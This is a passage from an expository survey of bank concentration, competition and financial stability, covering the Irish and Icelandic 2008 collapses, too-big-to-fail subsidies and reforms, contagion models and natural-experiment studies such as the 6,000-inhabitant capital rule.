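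On the night of 29 September 2008, the Irish government guaranteed €365 billion of its banks' debts, almost two and a half times the country's yearly national income. Officials thought the banks were short of cash but solvent. By May 2010, Honohan and colleagues expected the state to lose about €25 billion on Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide alone. The bill later grew, and in November 2010 Ireland needed a rescue loan from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Honohan and colleagues thought that the two largest banks might have survived without state aid if world markets had stayed calm. Smaller lenders that had grown fast had the worst losses relative to their size.

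### Iceland

Iceland had three dominant banks, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki. *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010), by the Special Investigation Commission that parliament appointed, attributes the collapse mainly to the banks' rapid growth. Their combined assets rose from slightly more than a year's national output at the turn of the century to nine times annual output by the end of 2007. A 10 percent loss on those assets would have equalled 90 percent of a year's output.

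The banks raised much of this money abroad, first by selling bonds and later through foreign deposits and short-term loans. They lent heavily to holding companies, whose main assets were often shares, and to their own principal owners. In the second half of 2007, as banks elsewhere cut back, the three parent banks more than doubled their lending to foreign customers. The Special Investigation Commission concluded that many of these customers had probably come to Iceland after other banks turned them down.

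The supervisor had the power to slow this growth by requiring more capital as the banks moved into riskier investment banking. The central bank could have kept its limits on the banks' foreign-currency positions, which would have forced them to hold more capital or lend less. Instead, it let them hold extra foreign assets, whose value in Icelandic krónur would rise if the króna fell. This helped the banks pass the supervisor's stress tests without raising new capital. The authorities could also have copied Spain, which made banks set aside larger reserves when their lending grew quickly.

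Iceland's financial supervisor, the FME, had not grown nearly as fast as the banks and had never overseen large international banks in hard times. It usually responded to violations with written comments instead of formal proceedings. Banks often hired away its staff by paying more. Although the FME had only three large banks to watch, it still fell behind because each one grew larger and more complicated every year.

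By 2008 Iceland's authorities had few good options left. A central bank can normally stop a run by lending to banks that are short of cash, but Iceland's could create only krónur, and the banks owed euros, pounds and dollars. At the end of 2007 the country's short-term debts, most of which had financed the banks, were 15 times the central bank's foreign reserves. When the central bank tried to borrow more foreign currency in 2008, only the central banks of Sweden, Norway and Denmark would help. The deposit insurance fund was also weak. The Special Investigation Commission notes that the fund's obligations had multiplied as the banks gathered deposits abroad, but the government had not changed the fund's rules.

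Iceland's supervisor took control of all three banks between 7 and 9 October 2008. The country could not have guaranteed all their debts, as Ireland had just done for its own banks. It moved the domestic business into new banks, protected domestic depositors and left foreign bondholders with most of the losses.

### Comparing the three countries

| | Canada | Ireland | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
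| Concentration | Six banks held about 90% of bank assets | Two large Irish-owned banks and several smaller ones, with strong foreign rivals | Three banks dominated |
| Common exposure | Mortgages, with government-backed insurance on many of the riskier ones | Irish property, financed partly by foreign borrowing | Foreign short-term debt and loans to holding companies |
| State's capacity to pay | Ample, and barely tested | Enough to guarantee the banks, but the state later needed a rescue | Far too small for the banks' foreign debts |
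| Supervisor's independence | Separate agency that set a firm limit on borrowing | Independent in law but deferential in practice | Small agency that seldom used its powers and lost staff to the banks |
| Result in 2008 | No bank failed | Nearly all Irish-owned banks needed state support | All three large banks collapsed |

Canada, Ireland and Iceland all had concentrated banking and a single main supervisor, so neither feature can explain why they fared so differently. The bank failures in Ireland and Iceland show that having only a few large banks to watch does not guarantee that a supervisor will keep them safe. Concentration may still make good supervision easier for an agency that is determined to do it. Canada's experience is consistent with that claim, but mortgage rules, diversified banks and limits on borrowing could also explain most of its stability.

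The failures do not show that having fewer banks made matters worse. Spain had 45 savings banks at the start of its crisis, and many of them made much the same property loans as the Irish banks. Lenders in a fragmented system can build up common exposure if they all believe in the same boom. The three countries are also not a fair sample, because economists discuss them for their extreme results. Other concentrated systems also had mixed results in 2008. Australia's four large banks survived, while the Dutch government had to nationalise one big bank and inject capital into another.

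Hindsight also affects the comparison. Investigators searched the Irish and Icelandic files for mistakes because the banks had failed. A similar search in Canada might have turned up ignored warnings and overly friendly examiners too, but nobody had the same reason to look. The link between deference and failure may therefore seem stronger than it was.

The state's capacity to pay is easier to assess because it depends on simple quantities, such as the size of the banks relative to the economy and the currency of their debts. Canada could have afforded a rescue that was impossible for Iceland, however good Iceland's supervision. Ireland could keep its banks open, partly because they could borrow euros from the European Central Bank, but their losses overwhelmed the state's finances.

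Contrary to the argument that concentrated banking systems are easier to supervise, Nyberg concluded from Ireland's crisis that a safe system cannot depend on alert supervisors if they tend to share the beliefs of the bankers they watch. His commission therefore suggested limiting how large banks could become relative to the economy, for example by requiring a bank to hold more capital as a share of its assets as it grew. Such rules still need enforcing, as Ireland's neglected limits on property lending show, but a supervisor can see that a bank has broken a fixed limit without predicting when a boom will end.

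## Size, government guarantees and shared risk: research after 2008

Nyberg wanted banks to hold more capital as they grew. After 2008 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agreed on a version of that rule for the biggest banks. Rescues had been expensive. Gabrieli and colleagues cite a study of 25 rich countries, where helping banks cost just over 7 percent of GDP on average between 2008 and 2014. Governments also wanted to end the decades-old belief that they would rescue any bank whose collapse would do enough damage.

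### The rescue of Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois, based in Chicago, was one of the largest American banks of the early 1980s. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* traces its crisis to rapid growth in oil and gas lending. The bank bought many of its loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that had barely checked its borrowers and failed in 1982. Illinois law barred Continental from opening branches, so it had few ordinary depositors and borrowed mainly from large investors. Deposit insurance covered only about 15 percent of what Continental owed.

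In May 1984 rumours set off a run by these large creditors, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days. On 17 May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed all creditors, however large their claims, and lent the bank $2 billion. When the run resumed that summer, the FDIC took an 80 percent stake in the bank's holding company. Shareholders lost their investment and managers lost their jobs. The FDIC eventually put its loss at about $1.1 billion.

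Regulators had feared that other banks would follow Continental. It provided services to hundreds of smaller banks, and at least 180 of them had a lot of money at stake in it. Researchers who later studied other banks' share prices found only weak signs that investors had expected the trouble to spread. At a congressional hearing that autumn, a senior regulator admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the country's largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

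### What an expected rescue is worth

Continental's owners lost everything, so it may seem odd that such a rescue would encourage other owners to gamble. It does so through the creditors. If they expect a rescue, they have as little reason as insured depositors to charge a risky bank more. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, a teaching text, breaks down the bank's saving on each dollar it borrows as

subsidy = probability of distress × probability of rescue if in distress × (creditors' loss without a rescue − their loss with one)

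Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of distress each year, and its creditors would then lose 40 percent of their money without a rescue. They need 0.8 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If they think a full rescue is 75 percent likely, they need only 0.2 points, so the subsidy is 0.6 points. On $500 billion of debt, that saves the bank $3 billion a year.

Now suppose the bank doubles its chance of distress to 4 percent. Creditors who expected no rescue would ask for another 0.8 points, but these creditors ask for only 0.2. The owners keep the extra return on the riskier assets, while the government bears three-quarters of the extra risk to creditors.

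Cheap funding also raises profits, which gives the owners more to lose if a rescue would wipe them out. By Marcus's reasoning, that should make them more careful. But this source of franchise value is unusual because it grows as the bank takes more risk. In the example, the subsidy rises from 0.6 to 1.2 points. If creditors think only large banks will get help, the subsidy also gives banks a reason to merge.

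Nobody can observe what a large bank would pay without the guarantee, so researchers estimate it in several ways:

- They compare the interest rates that large banks and similar firms pay on their bonds, or the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a default.
- They use a bank's share price to calculate what insuring its debt should cost, and compare this with the actual price. The gap measures the expected rescue if shareholders do not expect to benefit from it.
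- They compare the returns on large and small banks' shares, after adjusting for other risks.
- They compare two credit ratings of the same bank, one that allows for government support and one that does not.

CORE Econ reports 106 estimates of the subsidy to large banks' borrowing, drawn from 19 studies and covering 2007 to 2018, that range from about zero to 3.5 percentage points. The safest corporate bonds yielded between 3.4 and 6.3 percent in the same period, so the highest estimates imply a very large subsidy. Those high estimates are a poor guide to normal years, however, because the subsidy peaked during the crisis, when both distress and rescue seemed likely. Large banks may also borrow cheaply because they are better run or more diversified, and researchers adjust for these differences only as far as they can measure them.

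### The reforms and their results

The G20 reforms require the most important banks to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. These banks must also issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, a step called a bail-in. Supervisors watch these banks more closely, and governments and banks prepare plans for resolution, the orderly closing or restructuring of a failing bank without a general rescue.

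Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 82 of deposits and other protected debt, 11 of bail-in bonds and 7 of capital. It loses 10, which wipes out its capital and leaves its assets 3 short of its debts. The authorities cancel 3 of the bonds and turn the other 8 into shares. The bank now has assets of 90, debts of 82 and capital of 8, and taxpayers have paid nothing. But the bondholders have lost money, and if they are banks too, the bail-in could spread the trouble to them.

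The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, concluded that the reforms had made large banks safer and easier to resolve, with a net benefit to society. The Board was evaluating rules it had helped to develop, although it consulted six outside academics. Few banks had gone through resolution by then, so the evaluation relied mostly on indirect evidence such as market prices. Credit Suisse provided a more direct test in 2023.

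The consultation version of the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) finds mixed evidence on whether the subsidy shrank. Estimates from credit default swaps show that the funding advantage of the most important banks was significantly smaller in 2012–2019 than in 2009–2011. Estimates from the share prices of 33 European and American banks also show a large fall after 2012, though the advantage grew in some countries. Estimates from bond prices were inconsistent. On average, the advantage remained at least as large as before the crisis. That comparison may understate the effect of the reforms, because investors before 2007 underestimated the risk of a crisis and so had little reason to value a guarantee.

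The fall after 2012 is also hard to interpret, because the subsidy shrinks whether investors think a rescue is less likely or distress is less likely. They should think distress less likely when banks have more capital. In the example above, cutting the chance of distress from 2 to 1 percent would halve the subsidy even if everyone still expected a rescue.

Comparing companies within the same banking group avoids much of this difficulty. Under many resolution plans, investors in the parent company's bonds would bear the losses, in what is called a bail-in, so that its operating banks could stay open. Since 2014, insuring the parent's debt has become more expensive relative to insuring the operating banks' debt, which suggests that investors take the possibility of a bail-in seriously. Three rating agencies also cut the boost they gave banks' ratings for expected government support by more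 than one notch.

But when investors are eager for risk, they charge weaker banks no more than stronger ones for bail-in bonds. Governments have also continued to use public money to support small and medium-sized banks, even in countries with well-developed resolution rules. The Board found gaps in its information about who owned the bail-in bonds. Academics who responded to the Board were more sceptical than bankers, especially about whether resolution would work in a systemic crisis.

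In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) argued that too big to fail was "still with us" and that the Financial Stability Board had taken too narrow a view of capital. A bank with plenty of capital has less need to sell assets or cut lending after a loss, so its capital protects other banks and borrowers as well as its own creditors.

The Board also found that large banks had, on average, lost market share in their home countries. Smaller banks and other lenders took over that business, and total credit kept growing at about the same rate as GDP. The loss of market share is what one would expect if the guarantee had helped large banks grow, but the cost of the surcharges could also explain it.

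### Measuring a bank's contribution to a crisis

A surcharge should depend on how much harm a bank could do to the financial system, which its own chance of failure does not measure. SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would be short in a market crash. Suppose a bank owes 950 and its shares are worth 100. If a crash halved the share price, the bank would have capital of 50 and assets of 1,000. A capital target of 8 percent of assets would require 80, so the bank's SRISK is 30.

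A bank twice the size but otherwise identical would have an SRISK of 60. Large banks therefore score higher partly because SRISK rises with size, and two banks half the size could have the same total. To learn whether concentration matters, researchers have to compare the risk added by one large bank with the risk added by several small banks that do the same combined business.

Another common measure, CoVaR, starts from the loss that the financial system would exceed only in a bad year, say one in twenty. Researchers estimate this loss once with a particular bank in distress and once with the bank in its normal condition, and the difference is the bank's score. The score measures how closely the bank's distress is associated with losses across the system, but not whether the bank caused them.

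*Bank size and systemic risk* (Ratnovski, Laeven and Tong, 2014) found that large banks were riskier, and created more systemic risk, when they had less capital and less stable funding. Large banks that were organisationally complex or did more business in financial markets also created more systemic risk, although they were not individually riskier. A study that used only Z-scores would miss this systemic risk. The results support requiring large banks to hold extra capital more directly than breaking them up, because a large bank with ample capital and stable funding poses less of a threat.

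It has been harder to simplify the largest banks than to raise their capital. The Financial Stability Board found that the average bank on its list of global systemically important banks still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions.

The size of a country's whole banking sector is a separate matter. The Dutch central bank's *Size of the banking sector* (2018) notes that the crisis hit Ireland and Iceland hard, but that Greece, Italy and Portugal, which had much smaller banking sectors, also proved vulnerable.

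### How failures spread between banks

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) explains why banks hold deposits with one another even though these links can spread failures. In the model, customers in some regions need more cash than usual while customers elsewhere need less, so banks with spare cash can help those that are short. This works as long as the shortages and surpluses balance. If the system as a whole is short of cash, every bank tries to withdraw from the others, and a failure in one region can spread to all of them.

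Allen and Gale found that the pattern of deposits between banks affects whether one bank's failure ruins others. If each bank holds deposits with only one neighbour, that neighbour's failure can ruin it, but if every bank holds deposits with every other, each takes a small part of the loss and may survive.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that the advantage of dense links between banks disappears when a shock is large enough, and the links then spread the losses to every bank.

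Suppose there are four banks. Each has made 76 of loans to firms and lent 30 to other banks. It owes 70 to depositors and 30 to other banks, which leaves it with capital of 6. If a bank fails, its creditors share the loss in proportion to what it owes them. In a ring, each bank lends its 30 to a single neighbour. In a complete network, it lends 10 to each of the other three. Bank A then loses money on its loans to firms:

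| A's loss on its loans | What A repays per dollar | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 60 cents | A's lender loses 12 and fails; the other two banks survive | A's three lenders lose 4 each and survive |
| 76 | 30 cents | A's lender loses 21 and fails; the other two banks survive | A's three lenders lose 7 each, and all four banks fail |

In the complete network, no other bank fails until A's loss reaches 66, at which point all of them fail. A supervisor could watch such a system absorb several smaller shocks and wrongly conclude that it would absorb a larger one. Banks have little reason to correct the problem themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effects further along the chain.

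Eboli (2019), in *The Concentration of the Banking Industry and Its Exposure to Financial Contagion*, used models of this kind to study concentration. He kept the total loans, deposits, capital and interbank debts of the system constant and divided them among fewer or more banks of equal size. For a complete network, the smallest loss that brings down every bank is

E + (E − e) × h/d

where E is the capital of the whole system, e the capital of each bank, h what each bank owes its depositors and d what it owes other banks. With the totals in the example, this loss is 52 for two banks, 66 for four and 73 for eight. Concentration makes the system more fragile because more of its capital belongs to the bank that fails first, so less remains elsewhere to absorb the losses.

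In a ring, concentration makes small chains of failures less likely but a collapse of the whole system more likely. Concentration makes a star network safer. In a star, one bank at the center lends to and borrows from all the others, which have no links among themselves. When banks are fewer and larger, the bank at the center has more capital, so it takes a bigger shock to the outer banks to make it fail.

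These results help explain why a simple link between concentration and crises is hard to find, but they do not describe an actual banking system. The banks in Eboli's model are all the same size, whereas most countries have a few very large banks and many small ones. The model also leaves out depositor panics and forced asset sales.

Reforms have since made part of the network more like a star, with clearing houses at the center. Many derivatives trades between banks must now go through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller. This protects banks from one another's failures, but the failure of a clearing house would affect all the banks that use it. The Financial Stability Board noted that a small number of institutions, mostly large banks, account for most of the exposure to these clearing houses.

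### Diversification that makes banks alike

Banks can fail together even if they owe each other nothing. Suppose two assets are each worth 100, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing 30. Two banks each invest 100 and have capital of 12.

If each bank holds a different asset, each fails 10 percent of the time, and they fail together 1 percent of the time. If each holds half of both assets, a bad result for either asset costs each bank 15, which is more than its capital. Both banks then fail whenever at least one asset does badly, which raises each bank's chance of failure from 10 to 19 percent and the chance of joint failure from 1 to 19 percent.

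With capital of 20, each bank can survive a loss of 15, so the banks fail only when both assets do badly. Sharing then cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10 to 1 percent and leaves the chance of joint failure at 1 percent.

A merger gives the same figures. The combined bank holds both assets, and it fails 19 percent of the time if its capital is 24 and 1 percent of the time if its capital is 40. Diversification, which the concentration–stability view counts in favour of large banks, helps here only if the combined bank has enough capital to survive the loss of one asset.

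In 2010 Wagner, in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, found a less obvious cost. Diversification can make each bank safer and still make a systemic crisis more likely. To see how, suppose each asset's result is equally likely to be anything from a loss of 20 to a gain of 80, and each bank has capital of 10:

| | Each bank fails | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one asset | 10% | 1% |
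| Each bank holds half of both | 2% | 2% |

If both assets lose more than 10, both banks fail whether or not they diversify. But if one asset loses 18 and the other loses 5, only one of the specialised banks fails, while the diversified banks each lose 11.5 and both fail.

Wagner concluded that full diversification is not best for society if a systemic crisis costs more than the same number of separate failures, but the extra cost may need to be very large. Over a hundred years, the specialised banks in the example would have 18 single failures and one double failure on average, while the diversified banks would have two double failures. Diversification is therefore better unless a double failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one. If each specialised bank failed only 1 percent of the time, that threshold would rise to 198 times.

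Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, accept that diversified portfolios are more likely to default together. But they argue that banks usually judge diversification by value at risk, the loss a portfolio should have only a small chance of exceeding, and that diversification reduces risk when banks use this measure.

The Financial Stability Board found that the assets of globally important banks had gradually become more similar since the early 2000s. It did not attribute this to the post-2008 reforms, because these banks were less similar in countries that had implemented more of the rules for resolving failing banks.

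### Too many to fail

Small banks may have their own reasons to take the same risks as one another. In *Too many to fail* (2007), Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that when one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it. When most banks fail at once, few buyers remain, and the government does less damage by rescuing some of the failed banks than by closing them all. A bank that foresees this would rather fail alongside others than alone. In 1983, Diamond and Dybvig had made a similar remark about central bank lending.

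Suppose ten small banks can each lend to either property developers or farmers. Each kind of lending ruins the banks that chose it in 10 percent of years, independently of the other. If a bank fails alone, its owners lose a franchise worth 50. If most of the banks fail together, a rescue limits the loss to 20 for each bank's owners. Nine banks have already chosen property.

If the tenth bank also chooses property, its expected loss is 10 percent of 20, or 2. If it lends to farmers, it fails alone in 9 percent of years and with the others in 1 percent, for an expected loss of 4.7. It will lend to farmers only if surviving a property crash would bring it a gain of more than 30, perhaps because it could buy failed rivals cheaply. A large bank can do that more easily than a small one. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that the problem affects small banks more, whereas the too-big-to-fail problem mainly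 affects large ones.

The government could remove the temptation by promising never to rescue a group of failed banks, but the promise would be hard to believe because, once the banks had failed, rescuing them would do less damage than keeping the promise.

American regulators left insolvent thrifts open in 1981, which supports the model's account of how governments respond to many failures. But the thrifts shared the same risk because regulation had steered them into long fixed-rate mortgages, not for the reason the model gives. Their case also shows that lenders can share an exposure even when the industry is not concentrated. Splitting a large bank into ten small ones with the same mix of loans would leave the exposure unchanged.

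Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does competition affect bank systemic risk?*, found that banks' risks moved together less where competition was stronger, which suggests that competing banks choose more varied risks. They studied 1,872 listed banks in 63 countries from 1997 to 2009. They used share prices and debts to estimate how far each bank was from default, then calculated how much of the change in one bank's risk they could explain by changes at other banks in the same country.

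This result counts against the fear that competition drives banks into the same business. But the measure captures how closely banks' risks move together, not how large those risks are, and it covers only banks with traded shares. Because the study uses banks' market power to measure competition, the result also does not show what happens when the number of banks changes.

*Competition and Bank Risk the Role of Securitization and Bank Capital* (Altunbas, Marques-Ibanez and colleagues, 2019) covers the largest listed banks in 15 countries and compares competition before the 2007–2009 crisis with systemic risk during it. Banks with more market power created more systemic risk, but so did banks in more competitive industries. Both can be true because one bank may have market power in a country where most banks compete hard. A merger that gives a bank such power without reducing competition among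 the others could therefore add to systemic risk.

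## Natural experiments and pooled results, 2009 to 2024

Most of the studies so far compared banks that already faced different amounts of competition, which can't show that competition caused the differences in risk. Suppose an oil discovery turns a small town into a city. New banks open, all of them lend heavily, and several fail when the price of oil drops. A researcher would find that towns with many banks had many failures, but the boom produced both. Failures also change market shares, as when a slump ruins four of a town's five banks and leaves the fifth with a monopoly. And if one well-run bank wins most of a town's customers, concentration will coincide with safety, although good management caused both.

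*Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes the ideal test, in which an experimenter would randomly make it harder to open a bank in some of many otherwise identical towns. Nobody can run that experiment, but governments sometimes change entry rules for reasons that have little to do with the health of particular banks. Economists can then compare the affected banks with similar unaffected ones.

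### A capital rule that changed at 6,000 inhabitants

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, found such a rule in the National Banking Era, the half-century between the Civil War and the founding of the Federal Reserve in 1913. Anyone opening a national bank (one with a federal charter) had to raise a minimum amount of capital, which depended on the town's population at the latest census:

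- $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people
- $100,000 in a town of more than 6,000 and up to 50,000
- $200,000 in a larger town

This rule set only the minimum capital a bank needed to open, whereas modern rules require capital in proportion to a bank's assets. Once open, a bank could borrow as much as depositors would lend it. About two-thirds of new banks started with exactly the minimum, so the rule probably kept some founders from opening banks.

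The requirement applied only to new banks. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 inhabitants in the 1870 census to 7,094 in the 1880 census. From then on, opening a national bank there required twice as much capital, while existing banks continued under their old charters. If banks in such towns then behaved differently from banks in towns that stayed below 6,000, the likely reason is that they faced or expected less competition.

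Carlson and colleagues digitised the balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and followed the existing banks for about ten years after each of the 1870, 1880 and 1890 censuses. More than 95 percent of the towns they studied had only one or two national banks.

Towns that grow past 6,000 may differ from other towns in many ways, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at the threshold itself:

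outcome = α + β₁A + β₂(population − 6,000) + β₃A(population − 6,000)

Here A is 1 for a town with more than 6,000 people and 0 otherwise. The equation fits one line to the towns below the threshold and another to those above it, and β₁ is the gap between the two lines at 6,000. A 2019 draft reports that about 0.35 new national banks per town opened over the next decade just below the threshold and about 0.1 just above it, a gap of roughly −0.25.

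The method relies on a town of 5,900 people being much like a town of 6,100 except for the entry rule. The data mostly support this. Towns within 1,000 people of the threshold averaged 1.6 national banks on either side, with similar railway access and bank lending per person. When the researchers tried false thresholds well above or below 6,000, the drop in entry disappeared. They also found no significant change in the number of new state-chartered banks, which were not subject to the federal rule.

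The published estimates are as follows:

| Outcome over ten years | Effect of the higher barrier | Average in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth in existing banks' loans | 12 to 15 percentage points lower | 27 percent |
| Share of existing banks that failed | about 8 percentage points lower | 4 percent |

The effect on failures is larger than the average failure rate. This is possible because the effect applies only at the threshold, while the average covers all the towns, many of them much smaller. The effect implies that about 8 percent or more of the banks in towns with just under 6,000 people failed, and almost none in towns just above that size.

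The size of this effect is uncertain, though its direction was the same in every version of the study. The estimate was 5 points in the 2019 draft and 6 points in Carlson and colleagues' 2020 slides. In the published version, fewer than 300 observations of banks above the threshold were close enough to it to count. At the average failure rate, about 11 of those would be failures, so a few more could have changed the estimate noticeably.

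Other evidence suggests that banks protected by the higher barrier were more cautious, as Keeley's franchise value argument predicts. They had more capital relative to their loans, their deposits grew more slowly, and fewer of them held large amounts of property seized from borrowers.

### Competition without new banks or government guarantees

Even among towns where no new bank of any kind opened during the decade, loan growth was about 14 to 18 percentage points lower where the barrier to entry was higher. That gap was at least as large as in the full sample. Lending slowed soon after the census, before a shortage of new rivals could have had much effect. Carlson and colleagues concluded that banks in towns below the threshold had been lending freely to win customers before a newcomer could, and that banks in towns above it no longer needed to.

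Contestability mattered here even though concentration stayed the same, so counting banks would have shown no difference between these towns. But the test covered loan growth, not failures, so it doesn't prove that the threat of entry alone was enough to make banks fail. The barrier also meant that a new rival, having raised $100,000, would start out larger, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of fewer rivals from the effect of larger ones.

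Easier entry went with more failures in these towns even though the period had no deposit insurance, no central bank and no expectation of government rescues. Depositors stood to lose their own money, and shareholders had more at stake than they do today. Under a rule called double liability, the owners of a failed bank could lose their investment and up to the same amount again from their personal property. Much of the theory since Marcus has treated insured deposits as the reason banks can gamble cheaply. Government guarantees may worsen the effect of competition, but they cannot be its only cause.

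Banks failed more often where a second or third bank could enter more easily, which fits poorly with the argument that competition makes banks safer by lowering loan rates. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's U-shaped relation between competition and risk, a second or third bank is the most likely to reduce risk. A reduction should also be more likely in a farming town, where one bad harvest can hurt every borrower, because a wide margin protects a bank less when its loans default together.

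These were small, single-office banks that could not spread their lending across regions. The study counts their individual failures, some of them during the national panics of 1873 and 1893, but does not test whether competition made the panics more likely.

The rule made banking safer, but counties where a town had crossed the threshold also produced about $9 to $10 less farm output per person ten years later, compared with an average of $63. That seems a large difference for a rule that kept out roughly one bank for every four towns. These counties already had fewer farms before the rule affected them, which may explain part of the gap. The evidence that the rule reduced lending is stronger than the evidence that it made whole counties poorer.

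### Rechecking the census study

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) examined the article for the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who rerun published work. In *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, they reproduced nearly all the article's numbers from the original data and code, then varied some of the choices behind them.

The estimates for entry and lending were sensitive to a few of those choices. When Calef and colleagues controlled for growth in local manufacturing and farming, the drop in entry shrank to between 0.13 and 0.19 banks, and most of the estimates lost statistical significance. When they discarded the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, the effect on loan growth fell to between 7 and 10 percentage points and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The original researchers had capped those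 values instead, and the effect was slightly larger without the caps.

Some of these tests are less damaging than they look. In one version, adding the controls reduced the number of usable below-threshold observations from 441 to 142, which makes the estimate less certain. In another test, the jump in entry reversed direction when Calef and colleagues plotted only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves instead of straight lines. With so few towns, a handful of unusual ones near the threshold can bend the curve.

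Calef and colleagues judged the findings robust overall. But they reproduced the table on bank failures without running the same tests on it, so the result that matters most for stability has been checked the least. That result originally had the strongest statistical support.

### Branching reform in the United States

States removed their limits on bank expansion in different years, which gave economists a second natural experiment, this time in a system with deposit insurance and modern regulation. A researcher can compare changes in a state that has just reformed with changes over the same years in states that have not. If loan losses fall from 1.2 to 0.8 percent of loans in the first state and from 1.1 to 1.0 percent in the others, the researcher attributes 0.3 percentage points of the 0.4-point fall to the reform.

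Jayaratne and Strahan used this approach in a 1998 article and found that deregulation improved banks' performance. Loan losses and operating costs fell after states allowed statewide branching, and fell less after they admitted out-of-state banks. Better-run banks had grown at the expense of the rest. The threat of a takeover also gave managers a reason to lend more carefully.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, reached the opposite conclusion using a design that distinguishes between banks affected by the same wave of reform. They combined the dates when states opened their borders with the distances between states, reasoning that banks are more likely to expand nearby. If Georgia and Oregon both admitted banks from Florida in the same year, banks in Georgia would face a much greater competitive threat than banks in Oregon, despite the same change in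 law. Banks under more competitive pressure took more risk, and their profits and charter values fell.

In *Competition and bank stability* (2018), Goetz also studied falling entry barriers, in this case to urban markets, but found that more competition made banks safer. Their profits rose and their loan quality improved.

One reason for such conflicts is that the average loan in a state can become safer while every bank becomes riskier. Suppose half of a state's lending comes from good banks that lose 1 percent of their loans and half from weak banks that lose 3 percent, so the average loss is 2 percent. Competition pushes both groups into riskier lending, and their losses rise to 1.3 and 3.3 percent. But the good banks also win customers and end up making 90 percent of the loans, so the average loss falls to 1.5 percent. Jayaratne and Strahan's explanation depends heavily on this kind of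 shift in lending from weak banks to good ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues examined how individual banks responded to competitive pressure.

Diversification is another reason. A law that lets outside banks into a state often lets the state's own banks expand as well. A bank that had lent only to farmers can open offices in a city, which may make it safer even if competition by itself makes it riskier. A study of the whole reform measures both effects together. Carlson and colleagues considered this a serious weakness of research on branching. Their own setting avoided it because national banks could not open branches on either side of the threshold.

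Neither reason fully reconciles Goetz with Jiang and colleagues, because Goetz found the improvement at individual banks as well as in whole markets. The two studies disagree about profits, on which the franchise value argument depends. Competition lowers profit at a bank that already operates efficiently and has to cut its prices. It can raise profit at a bank left with high costs and careless lending by decades of protection, if new rivals force it to improve. Both kinds of bank existed in the United States when the limits ended, and the two studies' designs may have weighted them differently.

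The reforms are an even less reliable guide to the effects of concentration. They exposed local banks to new rivals, but they also set off a wave of mergers that left fewer, larger banks nationally. By the Cato Institute's count, the number of banks and thrifts with assets below $100 million has fallen 87 percent since 1992, although inflation accounts for some of the decline. Because competition and national concentration rose together, a finding that deregulation made banks safer could support either side of the debate over mergers.

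### Weak banks and large rivals in the Depression

The exit of weak banks also helps explain an older puzzle about the Great Depression. States that allowed branching had lower rates of bank failure, yet banks with branches were individually more likely to fail. If branching protected banks by diversifying their loans, we would expect banks with branches to fail less often than those without.

Carlson and Mitchener proposed in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* that branching made banking more stable mainly by increasing competition. Suppose 20 of 100 banks fail in a state without branching, while in a state with branching, 3 of 20 branch banks and 8 of 80 single-office banks fail. The branch banks fail at a higher rate than the single-office banks around them (15 percent against 10), but only 11 banks fail in total because competition has already removed the weakest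 single-office banks or forced them to improve.

In a 2009 article, the same economists tested the idea in California, where the bank that became Bank of America had built a large branch network. Single-office banks that competed with such networks cut costs, became more profitable, and were more likely to survive the Depression than those that faced no such competition. The networks tended to acquire the more profitable banks, so the higher survival rate was not simply the result of their buying up weak ones.

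This seems to contradict the census study, where the prospect of a rival made small-town banks riskier, but the newcomers were different. In California they were large and diversified, and a local bank that tried to outlend one would probably have lost. In the towns near the 6,000 threshold, the likely rival was another small bank with $50,000 or $100,000 of capital, which an existing bank could hope to keep out by lending more. Timing also matters, because competition that forces out weak banks during good years leaves a stronger system for the next slump, while the same pressure during a slump might directly cause bank failures.

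### Averaging the studies

Another way to handle conflicting results is to combine them in a meta-analysis. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies of competition and stability. The studies used different measures, such as the Lerner index, the H-statistic, the Z-score and counts of crises, so their raw results were not comparable.

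Zigraiova and Havranek therefore converted each estimate to a partial correlation. This measures how closely two things move together after a researcher has allowed for the other factors in the regression, on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula is

partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + df)

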